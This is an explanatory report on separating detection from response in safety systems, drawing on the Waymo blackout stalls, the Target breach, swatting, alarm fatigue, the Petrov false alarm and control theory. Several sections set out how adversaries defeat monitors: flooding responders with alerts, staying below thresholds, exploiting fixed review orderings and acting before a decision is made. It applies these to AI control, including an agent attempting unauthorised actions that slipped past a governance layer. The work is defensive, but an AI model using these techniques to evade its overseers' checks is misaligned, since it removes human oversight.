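| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a working fire. A Waymo blocks one of the units |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | Reports to the city about driverless cars reach their peak |

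Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two per car.

By Waymo's account, the system mostly worked. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In more than 96% of the long stops, the car drove on by itself. The rest ended in manual retrieval, and some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way of traffic. Many stops also had other causes, such as congestion or other drivers' erratic behaviour. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports Waymo's count of 62 retrievals by its own roadside teams or tow trucks, and two cars that first responders moved.

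The city's account describes how the stopped cars affected everyone else. Waymo keeps a hotline for first responders, and the city's 911 dispatchers called it 31 times between roughly 3 and 8 p.m. The calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. SFMTA counted 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before. A Waymo blocked a public transit vehicle in seven of the 42 incidents, and one of those vehicles was 41 minutes late.

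The blackout had therefore overloaded both remote assistance and the hotline. It had also increased 911 calls by about 40%, so callers waited while dispatchers were on hold with Waymo. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's executives himself and got through almost at once, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The hotline had also failed in an earlier emergency. On June 8, 2025, dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, which came only after a text from the mayor.

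These accounts are compatible, because the 96% describes how the stops ended, not how long they lasted. A car counts as having driven on by itself whether it waited three minutes or 50. The city can't check the durations or locations, which Waymo treats as confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company would not give the number of stops at a hearing in January. Waymo released the figure three weeks later. The city's own figures are probably too low, because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. SFMTA also accepts that it is hard to separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the blackout.

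Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That fits the published evidence. The cars detected their own uncertainty and requested help, and nothing suggests that the remote staff answered badly. But the software made the cars wait until they got an answer, and the company couldn't answer so many requests at once. The failure was almost entirely in the interface between detection and response.

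Koopman also thinks Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars had trouble. Waymo suspended it 55 minutes after the surge began. Its staff told a city hearing in March that they had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that PG&E's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic. Concern for passengers is a good reason to let existing trips finish, but a weak reason to accept new ones.

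### What changed after the blackout

Waymo's main change reduces the number of requests. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, and cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights, according to its product director, quoted in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). It has also set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, so staff can act sooner. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, also lists more training for hotline staff and a system for ranking problems by urgency in its summary of the March hearing. Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but gave no numbers.

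Removing the requests is a better remedy for a blackout than hiring more staff, because it works however many cars the company adds. But it also removes a check that Waymo once considered necessary. KQED reports that the 7,000 crossings passed without incident, which is encouraging but limited evidence that the check was unnecessary. Remote staff had confirmed some of those crossings, and even 7,000 unconfirmed crossings without a crash would be consistent with a crash rate as high as about one in 2,300 crossings.

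The remedy also applies only to dark traffic lights. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm in November 2026 and caused traffic jams, and that the company paused its San Francisco service again. The article doesn't indicate that remote assistance was overloaded, but it does show that a shared cause can stop many cars at once without any traffic light failing.

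California has also tightened its rules. Since July 1, 2026, companies have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The person who answers must be aware of the car's situation, so a call centre that only puts callers on hold would not comply. But the 30-second limit covers answering the call, not moving the car out of an ambulance's way. Companies must also report immobilisations, which the rules define as stops in a travel lane that end with someone retrieving or driving the car. Under that definition, about 96% of the long stops on December 20 would not have counted.

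SFMTA also wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, along with joint exercises to test them. An exercise that measured the time until the road was clear could reveal the problem that the 30-second rule misses.

### How false alarms wear down a responder

Frequent needless alarms can make people respond less well long before a queue forms. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, used video to observe 36 nurses for 210 hours. The patients' monitors raised 5,070 alarms. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward required no action. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when that patient's monitor had produced more of these needless alarms in the previous two hours. Alarm fatigue, the tendency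 to respond less to alarms after many needless ones, could explain this, but so could workload, since the study was observational.

Laboratory evidence supports this. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), about 90% of participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. If a quarter of the alarms were real, they responded to about a quarter.

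This matters for defence in depth because every added detector adds false alarms. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 100,000 conversations are harmful, and one detector catches 90 of them and flags 999 harmless ones. Two more detectors of the same quality, with independent mistakes, would raise the average number of harmful conversations caught to 99.9 and the number of false alarms to 2,967. If the analyst still acts on 90% of the correct alarms, the company stops about 90 harms instead of 81. If the extra alarms cause the analyst to fail to act on more than 19% of the correct alarms, the company stops fewer harms than it did with one detector. If the analyst acts on a random share of alarms equal to the share that are correct, the company stops about three harms with three detectors, down from about seven with one.

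Few analysts would be that indiscriminate, because they can look at what an alarm is about. Air traffic controllers can too, and they seem to cope better than the laboratory results suggest. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens et al., 2009) examined 495 alerts about aircraft on conflicting paths, of which 45% were false. Control centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that controllers there ignored true alerts or responded more slowly. They had often redirected the aircraft before the alert sounded. Controllers watch the traffic on radar anyway and can judge an alert against it, whereas a nurse outside a patient's room can only hear the alarm. False alarms probably do the most damage when the responder has no other way to check the problem.

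### The Target breach

In late 2013, attackers stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target, along with personal details of up to 70 million customers. Riley and colleagues reconstructed the breach for Bloomberg Businessweek in *Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers* (2014). Target had recently installed a malware detector from the security company FireEye. On November 30, the detector raised an alarm as the attackers installed the software they would use to move the card numbers out. Specialists in Bangalore saw the alarm and passed it to Target's security team in Minneapolis, which took no effective action. More alarms followed. Target's antivirus software had also flagged suspicious activity on the same server.

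The attackers began moving the stolen data out of Target's network on December 2, so the team had about two days in which isolating one server might have prevented the theft. Target did not remove the malware until December 15, three days after the US Department of Justice contacted the company.

Target had at least two working detectors and two groups of people watching them, but only the team in Minneapolis could act. Target later said that this team had evaluated the activity and decided it did not warrant immediate follow-up, which was the wrong judgement. Alarm fatigue is a plausible reason, since a large retailer's security tools produce many alerts, but the public accounts don't establish it. The alarm's generic label, which did not identify the malware, probably made the threat harder to recognise.

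FireEye's software could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had turned that function off. This was common practice, because security teams prefer to make the final decision themselves, and it was reasonable if the team looked at each alarm promptly. Once the team had set the alarm aside, no other safeguard was in place to stop the attackers from reaching the data.

### What should happen when nobody answers

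Target and Waymo chose opposite defaults for an unanswered alarm. At Target, operations continued as before, while at Waymo the car stayed where it was. A system can also degrade, or switch to a fallback.

| Default | Example | Cost when many alarms go unanswered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proceed | Target's network after the FireEye alarm | The harm that the alarm was about |
| Stop | A Waymo car at a dark signal | Blocked roads, which get worse with every stopped car |
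| Degrade | An Aurora truck that pulls off the freeway | Reduced service, and the need for a safe place to pull off |

The best default depends on how long the answer will take. Suppose a car blocking a junction does one unit of harm a minute, while pulling over and ending the trip does two units in total. If the answer will come in ten seconds, the car should wait, but if it will take 15 minutes, the car should pull over at once. Waymo's rule to wait worked well as long as replies were quick, but it became a bad rule that evening because replies were slow.

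A car that has no estimate of how long the answer will take could wait for two minutes and then pull over. If the answer comes in time, waiting was the best choice. If it doesn't, the car causes two units of harm by waiting and two by pulling over, when pulling over immediately would have caused only two. The car therefore never causes more than twice the harm it would have caused if the length of the wait had been known in advance. It could do better if the remote-assistance software sent back an estimate of the wait, which is easy to calculate from the length of the queue.

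Chemical plants often use a similar arrangement. An alarm gives the operator a chance to fix the problem and keep the plant running, and if the readings get worse, an automatic trip shuts the plant down. It made sense for Target to leave the first decision to a person, because automatic deletion might have removed legitimate software from its tills in the busiest shopping week of the year. But Target could also have set a timer to isolate any flagged server after a day without a recorded decision. The timer would have acted before the data left, but only if looking at the alarm didn't count as a decision.

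For AI agents, the default can vary with the action. An agent waiting for approval to delete a database can stop, because the deletion can be done later. Stopping halfway through moving a hospital's records is riskier, so the developer first needs a way to return the records to a consistent state. An agent that only needs to read a public web page can probably proceed.

A default that is safe for one machine can be dangerous when thousands use it at once. One car stopped at a junction is a nuisance, but other drivers can go around it. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the road. Designers therefore need to test each default as if every machine will fall back on it at the same moment, whether from a blackout or a deliberate overload of the responder.

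## How an adversary can exploit the division

An attacker, unlike a blackout, can respond to how a company has set its thresholds. A student who wants to avoid an exam can empty the school by setting off the fire alarm, even though the alarm and the evacuation plan both work as designed. The school may have decided to evacuate at every alarm because false ones were rare, and that rule was good until a student had a reason to exploit it.

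### When alarms become choices

Suppose a company automatically disconnects any server on which its detector reports an intrusion. In a normal year, ten alarms are correct and ten are false. If the benefit of a correct response, $B$, is nine times the cost of a needless one, $C$, the company gains $90C$ and loses $10C$, for a net gain of $80C$.

An attacker then sets off 80 more false alarms that look like real ones. Only one alarm in ten is now correct, so responding to all of them has a net gain of zero, the same as ignoring them all. The attacker has made the detector and responder worthless without breaking into any servers.

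If each provoked alarm costs the attacker $k$, the attack costs $80k$ and does $80C$ of harm. For an attacker who gains as much as the company loses, the response is therefore a weapon whenever

$$k < C$$

The cost $k$ includes time, equipment and the risk of punishment. The company can defend itself by raising $k$ as well as by lowering $C$. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, which raises $k$.

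An attacker also chooses when and where the response happens. Eighty disconnections that would be a nuisance if spread over a year could halt the business if they all came within an hour. The attacker can pick the cases where $C$ is highest, so $C$ is no longer an average over typical cases.

The detection rate can change too. Suppose the detector catches every attack of nine kinds and half the attacks of a tenth. If all ten were equally common in the past, its measured detection rate is 95%, but the rate falls to 50% once attackers use only the tenth kind. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) models attackers who respond to an auditing policy in this way, weighing what they would gain against the likelihood and consequences of detection. In the model, a good policy can also deter some attackers altogether, whereas no threshold can deter a blackout.

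### The traffic-cone protests

In the summer of 2023, an anonymous San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel found that it could stop a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its hood. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reports that the group opposed the expansion of Waymo's and Cruise's taxi services and posted a video showing how the cones worked. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes a protest in which two people checked that a car was empty, placed the cone and left. The car flashed its lights and stayed where it was. By late August the group had stopped cars this way dozens of times.

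Stopping was a defensible response. A cone on the hood could block a sensor or fall into traffic. Objects rarely land there by accident, so a rule to stop and wait for help would normally cause a company very little trouble, but the protesters made the rule apply more often. Neither company answered questions about why a cone disabled its cars, so it isn't certain that the software worked as specified.

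We can use the model to roughly estimate how effective the tactic was. The news site Mission Local accompanied four members on July 8. They met at about 9:30 p.m. and reached their third and last car at 10:40. If their time was worth \$15 an hour, each car cost them about \$23. If each stop cost the company \$60 in lost fares and staff time, which is a made-up figure, $k$ was less than half of $C$, even without counting delays to other drivers.

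$C$ depends heavily on who can end the stop. According to KQED, a car stayed put until someone removed the cone, but KSL-TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reports that a technician had to reset the car. If any passer-by could free a car, the stops would often be short and $C$ would often be low.

The protesters, however, cared more about publicity than money. An organiser said they wanted a funny image that would attract attention, and their protest drew millions of views online. Getting the cars moving sooner would have reduced the companies' losses but might not have ended the protest, since a car needs to be stuck for only a minute to make a good video.

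The protesters also had to be there in person, which limited the damage. At the July 8 rate, if each car was back in service within an hour, one group could keep only two or three cars out of service at a time, and Waymo and Cruise together ran up to about 400 in the city at night. Someone who could trigger the same response over the internet would not have this limit.

The natural defence is to limit the harm an automatic response can do. For example, a remote worker could look through the car's cameras, see that the object is a cone, and let the car creep to the kerb. The car would then no longer block the road, but it would still be out of service. This takes staff time, and it relaxes a rule that would protect a person lying on the hood. Cruise's crash that October showed how badly a car can misjudge whether it is safe to pull over.

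Developers can also look for needless stops before an attacker does. For *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), Wan, Shen and colleagues built a tool that searches driving software for situations where the car gives up a manoeuvre that it should continue under normal driving rules. They tested three planners, which decide when a car stops or changes lanes, from the open-source systems Apollo and Autoware. The tool found nine weaknesses, seven of which could stop a car permanently. In one simulated case, cardboard boxes entirely off the road permanently stopped a car on an empty street.

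These weaknesses lie in how the planner responds to objects it has recognised correctly, so better object recognition would not fix them. Wan and colleagues suggest that developers err towards caution because a single fatal crash can ruin a company. This caution is reasonable if objects end up beside the road by chance, but an attacker can put them there on purpose.

### Hoax emergency calls

The response did little harm in the cone protests, but some responses are themselves dangerous. "Swatting" means reporting a false emergency, such as a shooting, so that armed police rush to the victim's address. In August 2026 the FBI warned that these calls waste public resources, distract emergency staff from real emergencies, and can lead to injuries or deaths.

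On August 21, 2025, police swarmed Villanova University within minutes of a report of a gunman and found no shooter, according to PolitiFact. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga had a similar hoax the same day. An expert quoted in Axios' *School shooter hoaxes will only get worse, experts say* (2025) explained that a school offers far more disruption than a single home, which means that an attacker who picks a school is choosing a target where $C$ is high.

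Hoax emergency calls are also cheap. The Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026) found that groups sell them for about \$50 to \$75. If a call draws 20 officers for two hours at \$75 an hour each, the police spend \$3,000, or 40 to 60 times the price, not counting the fear and the risk of a shooting. In the report's survey of emergency call centres, 641 of 766 respondents had handled at least one hoax in the previous year, and 68 had handled more than ten. Centres that had received hoaxes may have been more likely to reply, but another 60 couldn't say how many they had received.

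Diaz (2026) reported in *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers* that synthetic voices and sound effects make hoax calls remarkably believable. The survey recorded 262 cases of apparently AI-generated voices, but dispatchers recognised them by signs such as a robotic tone, so the count would have missed more convincing voices.

Limiting the response to a reported shooting is hard to accept, because if police sent two officers to check every report before sending more, a real gunman would have extra minutes to kill people. It would be better to send help at once but change how officers behave when they arrive. The FBI notes that a real emergency generally produces several calls, so when only one person has reported a mass shooting on a crowded campus, a dispatcher could warn the officers to approach with more caution.

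This check works less well at private homes, which were the most common targets in the survey. A real emergency in a home may have only one witness, so a single call is weak evidence of a hoax. Officers who treat it as a probable hoax could also be slow to protect someone.

### Using up the responder's capacity

An attacker can also trigger alarms to keep the responder from handling others. This has the same effect as the accidental overload during San Francisco's blackout, except that the attacker can choose the worst moment.

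*Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) simulated this for a security centre modelled on one at the US Army Research Laboratory. About 1,919 alerts arrived per hour, and the regular staff could check 1,920. The centre could also call in extra analysts for up to 28,800 more checks over two weeks, about 4.5% of regular capacity for that period. It used a rule trained on random surges to decide when to call them in. The centre considered an average wait of more than four hours unacceptable.

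The rule kept the wait at or below three hours in all 500 simulated runs against an attacker who could add 28,800 alerts, even when the attacker could send them all at once. An attacker with a daily limit but 10% more alerts pushed the wait above four hours in 22% of all hours. The increase was 2,880 alerts, or about an hour and a half of normal traffic. The regular staff had almost no spare time to work off a backlog, so the delays persisted once the reserve ran out.

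A different attack exploited the fact that the centre had to book an extra analyst for at least 15 minutes, enough for 60 checks. The attacker added alerts in smaller amounts, so the centre used up its reserve on little work, and the wait was unacceptable in 12% of hours. Shah and colleagues then retrained the rule against this attacker. Under the new rule, the centre let queues grow slightly longer before calling anyone in, and the wait stayed below two hours 95% of the time.

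Reserved capacity therefore helps, but only if it can handle roughly as many alerts as the attacker can send. At \$60 an hour per analyst, the reserve would cost \$7,200 every two weeks. If false alerts cost the attacker a tenth of a cent each, sending 28,800 of them would cost under \$30. Besides hiring, the defender needs to make alerts more expensive to provoke, or to group similar ones so that an analyst can check them together. However, a real attack can end up in a group that the analyst dismisses.

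Another option is to reserve some analysts for the worst cases. If two of ten analysts handle only alarms about irreversible harm, a flood of minor alarms can't delay their work, though other alarms get a fifth less attention. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the US standards agency's official guidance, similarly advises against handling incidents in the order they arrive and recommends ranking them by factors such as how important the affected system is and whether it can recover. However, an attacker who can make a false alarm look serious will reach the reserved analysts too.

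### Staying below the threshold for action

A detector may pick up harmful conduct but score it too low to trigger a response. If the responder evaluates each event separately, an attacker can do a lot of harm in small steps.

The defence is to add up weak signals. Suppose one in 1,000 accounts belongs to an attacker, and an attacker's account is twice as likely as an ordinary user's to produce a given weak signal. One signal raises the probability that the account is an attacker's from 0.1% to 0.2%, which is too low to justify a response. If the signals are independent, each further one doubles the odds, so after ten the odds are 1,024 to 999, a probability of about 51%.

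Treating signals as independent is a strong assumption. A crime novelist may trigger ten signals for one innocent reason, and the rule would count that reason ten times. Signals also accumulate over time, so if the average user triggers one a month, a rule that acts on the tenth will act against that user after ten months. Counting only the last 30 days avoids this, but then a patient attacker can spread the same conduct over a longer period.

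Adding up signals also requires keeping records on people who have done nothing that justifies action, and linking those records to the right person. OpenAI's system failed to link the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account to her banned one. Nelson and colleagues recommend software that combines related data from several sources, and note that a service provider can sometimes detect an attack before its customers do because it sees events across all its customers. They add that the provider may hold sensitive data, so customers should plan for a dishonest employee or a break-in at the provider. They also note that signs of an attack may be clearer later, but the damage may be much larger by then.

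Reviewers can also choose some alarms at random. Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, warn that if reviewers always rank alarms in the same order, an attacker can stick to conduct that reviewers rarely investigate. Suppose a team can review 100 of 1,000 daily alarms and always picks the highest-scoring ones. An attacker who stays out of the top 100 is never reviewed. If the team instead uses ten of its reviews on alarms chosen at random from the bottom 900, each low-scoring act has about a 1.1% chance of review, and an attacker who commits 100 of them has a 67% chance of having at least one reviewed. In exchange, the alarms ranked 91st to 100th go unread each day.

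Tong and colleagues used machine learning to find a much more refined randomized policy, by training a defender and an attacker against each other. In tests on detecting fraud and network intrusions, the policy beat the alternatives in nearly all cases. They assumed the attacker knows the policy and can see which alarms are still waiting, so a real attacker with less information should do worse.

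### Acting before anyone decides

If a decision takes four hours, an attacker has four hours after the alarm to finish. A delay that is harmless on average may still leave enough time for an attacker who plans around it.

The responder sometimes delays on purpose. Nelson and colleagues describe security teams that redirect an intruder to an isolated system so that they can watch and gather evidence. They warn that the intruder could gain more access or compromise other systems while the team watches, and they advise consulting the legal department first.

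A provisional hold removes much of the attacker's advantage by automatically blocking an action until staff decide whether to allow it. Suppose a bank's detector gives a \$10,000 payment a 2% chance of being fraudulent. Cancelling a legitimate payment would cost the customer \$500, so cancelling is worthwhile only if the chance of fraud is above about 4.8%. A four-hour hold costs the customer \$20, so holding is worthwhile if the chance is above about 0.2%, assuming the review reaches the right answer. At 2%, the bank should hold the payment but not cancel it.

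The official guidance supports the idea without using the term. It suggests that organisations consider automatic containment, such as moving an infected computer to an isolated network, while still letting staff choose actions. It also suggests considering how long each measure should last, with examples ranging from a few hours for an emergency workaround to a permanent fix. The guidance doesn't measure how much harm such holds prevent.

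An attacker can deliberately trigger holds, which delay many innocent people. The cars with cones on their hoods were effectively on hold until someone arrived. The bank must also decide what happens when a hold reaches its time limit. If the payment then goes through automatically, an attacker can benefit from keeping the reviewers busy with a flood of alarms. If it stays blocked, the same flood can stop honest customers from paying their rent. The bank could release small payments and keep large ones blocked, which would reduce both kinds of harm but not eliminate them.

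### Evidence from AI systems

AI control researchers plan for a model that may work against its overseers, so they have to consider these weaknesses even without a human attacker.

There is little public evidence that anyone has exploited the division between detection and response in an AI system. The cone protests affected real driverless cars, but the companies did not explain the rules that stopped the cars. Wan and colleagues demonstrated their attacks on planners that follow hand-written rules, using simulation and recorded driving data. In the hoax calls, AI was at most the caller's tool. Shah and colleagues simulated a queue of ordinary security alerts.

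Chatbots and AI agents are even harder to assess from outside. Without figures on OpenAI's human reviews, for example, an outsider couldn't tell whether attackers had overloaded the reviewers or acted before the reviewers made a decision. The lack of well-documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

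## Whether detection and response should be separate or joined

Most of the failures described so far happened at a handover between detector and responder. Giving both jobs to a single component would remove the handover. Engineers who keep the jobs apart have four main reasons. They can verify a small detector by itself, and separate parts are less likely to fail at the same moment. Separation also prevents one faulty part from both misjudging a situation and acting on the mistake. The fourth reason is that a response as grave as a missile launch needs human judgement.

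### Verifying a small detector

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot control system designed around separate oversight. An AI agent plans the robot's work, but every action has to pass through a governance layer. The layer first checks whether the rules allow the action. A watcher then monitors the action as it runs, and a recovery manager decides what to do if something goes wrong. Because this layer is the only route to the robot's motors, the researchers could prove that no action skips the checks. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent works, so a company could replace the agent without redoing the proof.

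The proof doesn't show that the checks are right. In 1,000 simulated trials, the agent attempted 507 unauthorised actions, and 17 of them passed the checks. This kind of gap can have serious consequences in a real system, as when the Ariane 5 rocket was lost even though its inertial units responded to an exception exactly as their specification required.

This reason for separation also applies to fewer detectors than it seems to. Rules about permissions and speed limits are simple enough for a proof, but the neural networks that judge chatbot conversations or camera images are not. Engineers can still usefully test such a network by itself, but the test covers only the cases they include.

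### Whether separate parts fail separately

A robot can wrongly report that it has grasped an object. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* describes one physical system, called Physical Agency, that overrides such a report when a sensor shows that the gripper is empty.

The benefit of separate parts comes from using different evidence, which they don't always do. Ariane 5's identical units, for example, stopped almost together. One component that read both a camera and the gripper sensor could catch many of the same false reports, but unlike with separate parts, a single software fault could make it ignore both readings.

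### Requiring more than one part to agree

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American ships forced a Soviet submarine to dive. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) recounts that the submarine's captain became convinced war had broken out and almost launched a nuclear torpedo. Three officers had to agree to the launch, and one refused, so the captain couldn't act alone on his mistaken belief.

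The same rule makes it harder to act when action is right. Suppose each of three officers has a 10% chance of wrongly agreeing to a launch and a 10% chance of wrongly refusing one, independently of the others. All three would agree to an unjustified launch only 0.1% of the time, but at least one would block a justified launch 27% of the time. This trade-off makes sense for launching a nuclear torpedo but would be terrible for applying a car's emergency brakes.

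Separating detection from response also gives no protection if the responder always accepts the detector's judgment. In Austin, a remote worker and a driverless car were separate, but the car apparently moved because of one wrong word from the worker.

### The false missile warning of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow when its computers reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the bunker's job was to validate warnings from a new satellite system before forwarding them to the main command centre. Petrov phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. No missiles arrived. Forden and colleagues think the satellite had detected sunlight reflected from high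 clouds above a missile base in Montana.

Petrov used information that the computers did not. He reasoned that nobody would start a war with just five missiles. He also told BBC News (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013) that a group of radar operators had registered nothing, and that the alert had passed 28 or 29 checks so cleanly that he became suspicious. American officers had a similar clue in 1960, when a radar in Greenland mistook the rising moon for a Soviet attack while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

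These cases are good evidence that a person can catch a detector's mistake by using information the detector doesn't have. But the person needs enough information to form a separate opinion. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) warns that people normally don't know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they can't be certain its assessment is correct. An officer who saw only an AI's verdict would have little to compare it with.

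The written procedure deserves less credit than Petrov does. BBC News reports that the protocol required the duty officer to base the decision on the computer readouts, which all indicated an attack. Petrov believed that his colleagues, who were trained to obey orders, would have confirmed the attack. If so, the safeguard depended on who was working that night. He was later reprimanded, officially for mistakes in the logbook, but he thought the investigators wanted a scapegoat. Other officers who heard about this would have had less reason to reject the next alarm.

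One good outcome also can't show how well people judge such warnings in general. An officer who dismissed every alarm without thinking would have made the same correct decision that night. Petrov put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50, and nobody knows how he would have handled a real attack.

The outcome also doesn't show that he prevented a war. BBC News says retaliation would have been almost certain if he had reported an attack, but Forden and colleagues say the launch arrangements at the time are unclear. The warning may have gone to the General Staff automatically. At least three higher levels of command would have assessed it, and Soviet forces were organised mainly to retaliate after nuclear explosions on their own territory.

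Other false alarms add only a little evidence. Sweeney's article mentions seven from 1960 to 1995, including Petrov's, and none led to a launch. Even if human judgement had decided all seven, that record would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a 35% chance of disaster each time. The sample is also biased, because a false alarm that started a nuclear war might have left no one to record it. Nor did human judgement decide every case. In 1979, radar and satellite reports exposed the mistake when computer errors indicated 2,200 incoming missiles.

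The Soviet Union drew a similar lesson. All five launch warnings in 1983 came from one satellite watching one area, so they were hardly stronger evidence than a single warning. The following year, according to Forden and colleagues, the country apparently assigned another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle, so at least one of the two views would be free of reflections at any moment. This protects against false warnings caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds, whoever is on duty, but not against errors nobody has anticipated.

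### Why the two parts depend on each other

One argument for joining detection and response is that a team can't set the detection threshold well without knowing the response. Zhang and colleagues' experiments support this, since detectors did better when they learned to predict the value of a handover.

The dependence also runs the other way, because the best response depends on the detector's errors. Suppose a robot's motor develops a fault that pushes the arm with a force $f$, typically about 2 newtons. A detector estimates the force, and a controller pushes back with a fraction $g$ of the estimate. If the average squared force is 4, and the detector's errors are independent of the fault and have an average square of $\sigma^2$, the average squared force left over is

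$$4(1-g)^2 + g^2\sigma^2$$

which is smallest when $g = 4/(4+\sigma^2)$. With an accurate detector ($\sigma^2 = 1$), the controller should cancel 80% of the estimated force. With a poor one ($\sigma^2 = 4$), it should cancel half. If it cancels the whole estimate from the poor detector, the leftover is 4, the same as if it had done nothing. An engineer who chose $g$ while testing with perfect estimates would have chosen exactly that.

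### How two stable parts can be unstable together

Control engineers have studied this problem for decades as fault-tolerant control, which adjusts when part of a machine fails. Lan and Patton's *A new strategy for integration of fault estimation within fault-tolerant control* examines a version in which a detector continuously estimates the size of the fault and a controller compensates for it. Under ideal conditions, the separation principle lets engineers design the two independently, because the combined system is stable if each part is. But engineers' models of machines are nearly always slightly wrong, and Lan and Patton show that the principle does not hold in that case.

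A simplified version needs only two quantities. Let $x$ be how far the machine is from its target and $e$ the error in the detector's estimate. A dot means the rate of change per second:

$$\dot{x} = -\alpha x + \kappa e \qquad\qquad \dot{e} = -\lambda e + \delta x$$

The controller pulls the machine back towards its target at rate $\alpha$, but errors in the estimate push it away with strength $\kappa$. The detector corrects its errors at rate $\lambda$. The last term, $\delta x$, exists because the model is wrong, so as the machine moves away from its target, the detector wrongly registers some of the movement as a fault.

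Separate design works when the model is perfect, because $\delta$ is then zero. The estimation error dies away whatever the machine is doing, and the controller then brings the machine back.

When $\delta$ is not zero, each part disturbs the other. A constant error $e$ would eventually hold the machine at a distance of $(\kappa/\alpha)e$ from its target. Holding the machine at that distance would in turn produce an error $\delta/\lambda$ times as large. One trip around the loop therefore multiplies the original error by

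$$\frac{\kappa}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{\delta}{\lambda}$$

If $\kappa$ and $\delta$ are positive, disturbances die out when this product is below 1 and grow when it is above 1.

Take $\alpha = 1$, $\lambda = 2$ and $\kappa = 3$. The detector team holds the machine at its target and sees the error shrink. The controller team supplies perfect estimates and sees the machine return to its target. Both tests pass. But if $\delta$ is 1, the product is 1.5, and after a small bump the machine's distance from its target eventually doubles about every 2.3 seconds. If $\delta$ is 0.5, the product is 0.75 and the pair is stable but recovers slowly, with its slowest disturbances taking 3.9 seconds to halve, compared with 0.7 seconds in the controller team's test.

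Designing the parts one after the other may not solve the problem. With $\delta = 1$ and the controller already fixed, the detector needs a $\lambda$ above 3. If sensor noise limits $\lambda$ to 2.5, no acceptable detector exists. A gentler controller with $\kappa = 2$ would have needed a $\lambda$ just over 2. Lan and Patton criticise an earlier two-step method because the controller chosen in the first step might leave the second without a solution. Their method calculates both designs in a single optimisation, which also limits how much outside disturbances affect the machine.

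They demonstrated it on a model of an electric motor. Lan's *Robust model-based fault estimation and fault-tolerant control* gives the control of wind-turbine blades as a practical motivation. This work proves that two sound parts can interact badly, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with separately designed products.

Some systems tolerate the interaction. *Revisiting Certainty Equivalence* (2026) finds that a machine with fewer motors than directions of movement can stay within a calculable distance of its target even though the separation principle fails, as long as the controller removes error faster than bad estimates add it. Otherwise, the machine may drift away.

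### When the parts respond too late to each other

Delay can have the same effect even if both parts are accurate. If a shower is slow to respond, for example, you may keep turning up the heat because the water is still cold, and then it scalds you.

Suppose a controller corrects a machine's position in proportion to how far it was from its target $\tau$ seconds ago:

$$\dot{x}(t) = -k\,x(t-\tau)$$

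By a standard result, the machine settles only if $k\tau < \pi/2$. With $k = 2$, the total delay $\tau$ must stay below about 0.79 seconds. If the detector and responder each take 0.5 seconds, each passes a test in which the other is instantaneous, but together they take a full second and the machine swings further each time. Unlike a missed braking deadline, this failure can occur without an outside hazard, because the late corrections themselves create the danger. Lan and Patton list variable and unknown delay among the reasons it is difficult to build fault-tolerant controllers that switch their behaviour after an alarm.

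AI agents can form similar loops. In one of Vasudev and colleagues' runs, the critic's first intervention led to a second. No one has published a stability limit like this machine's for agents, and an agent's behaviour may be too irregular for a simple formula. A chatbot rule that ends the conversation carries less risk because it leaves the detector nothing to react to, although the user can start a new one.

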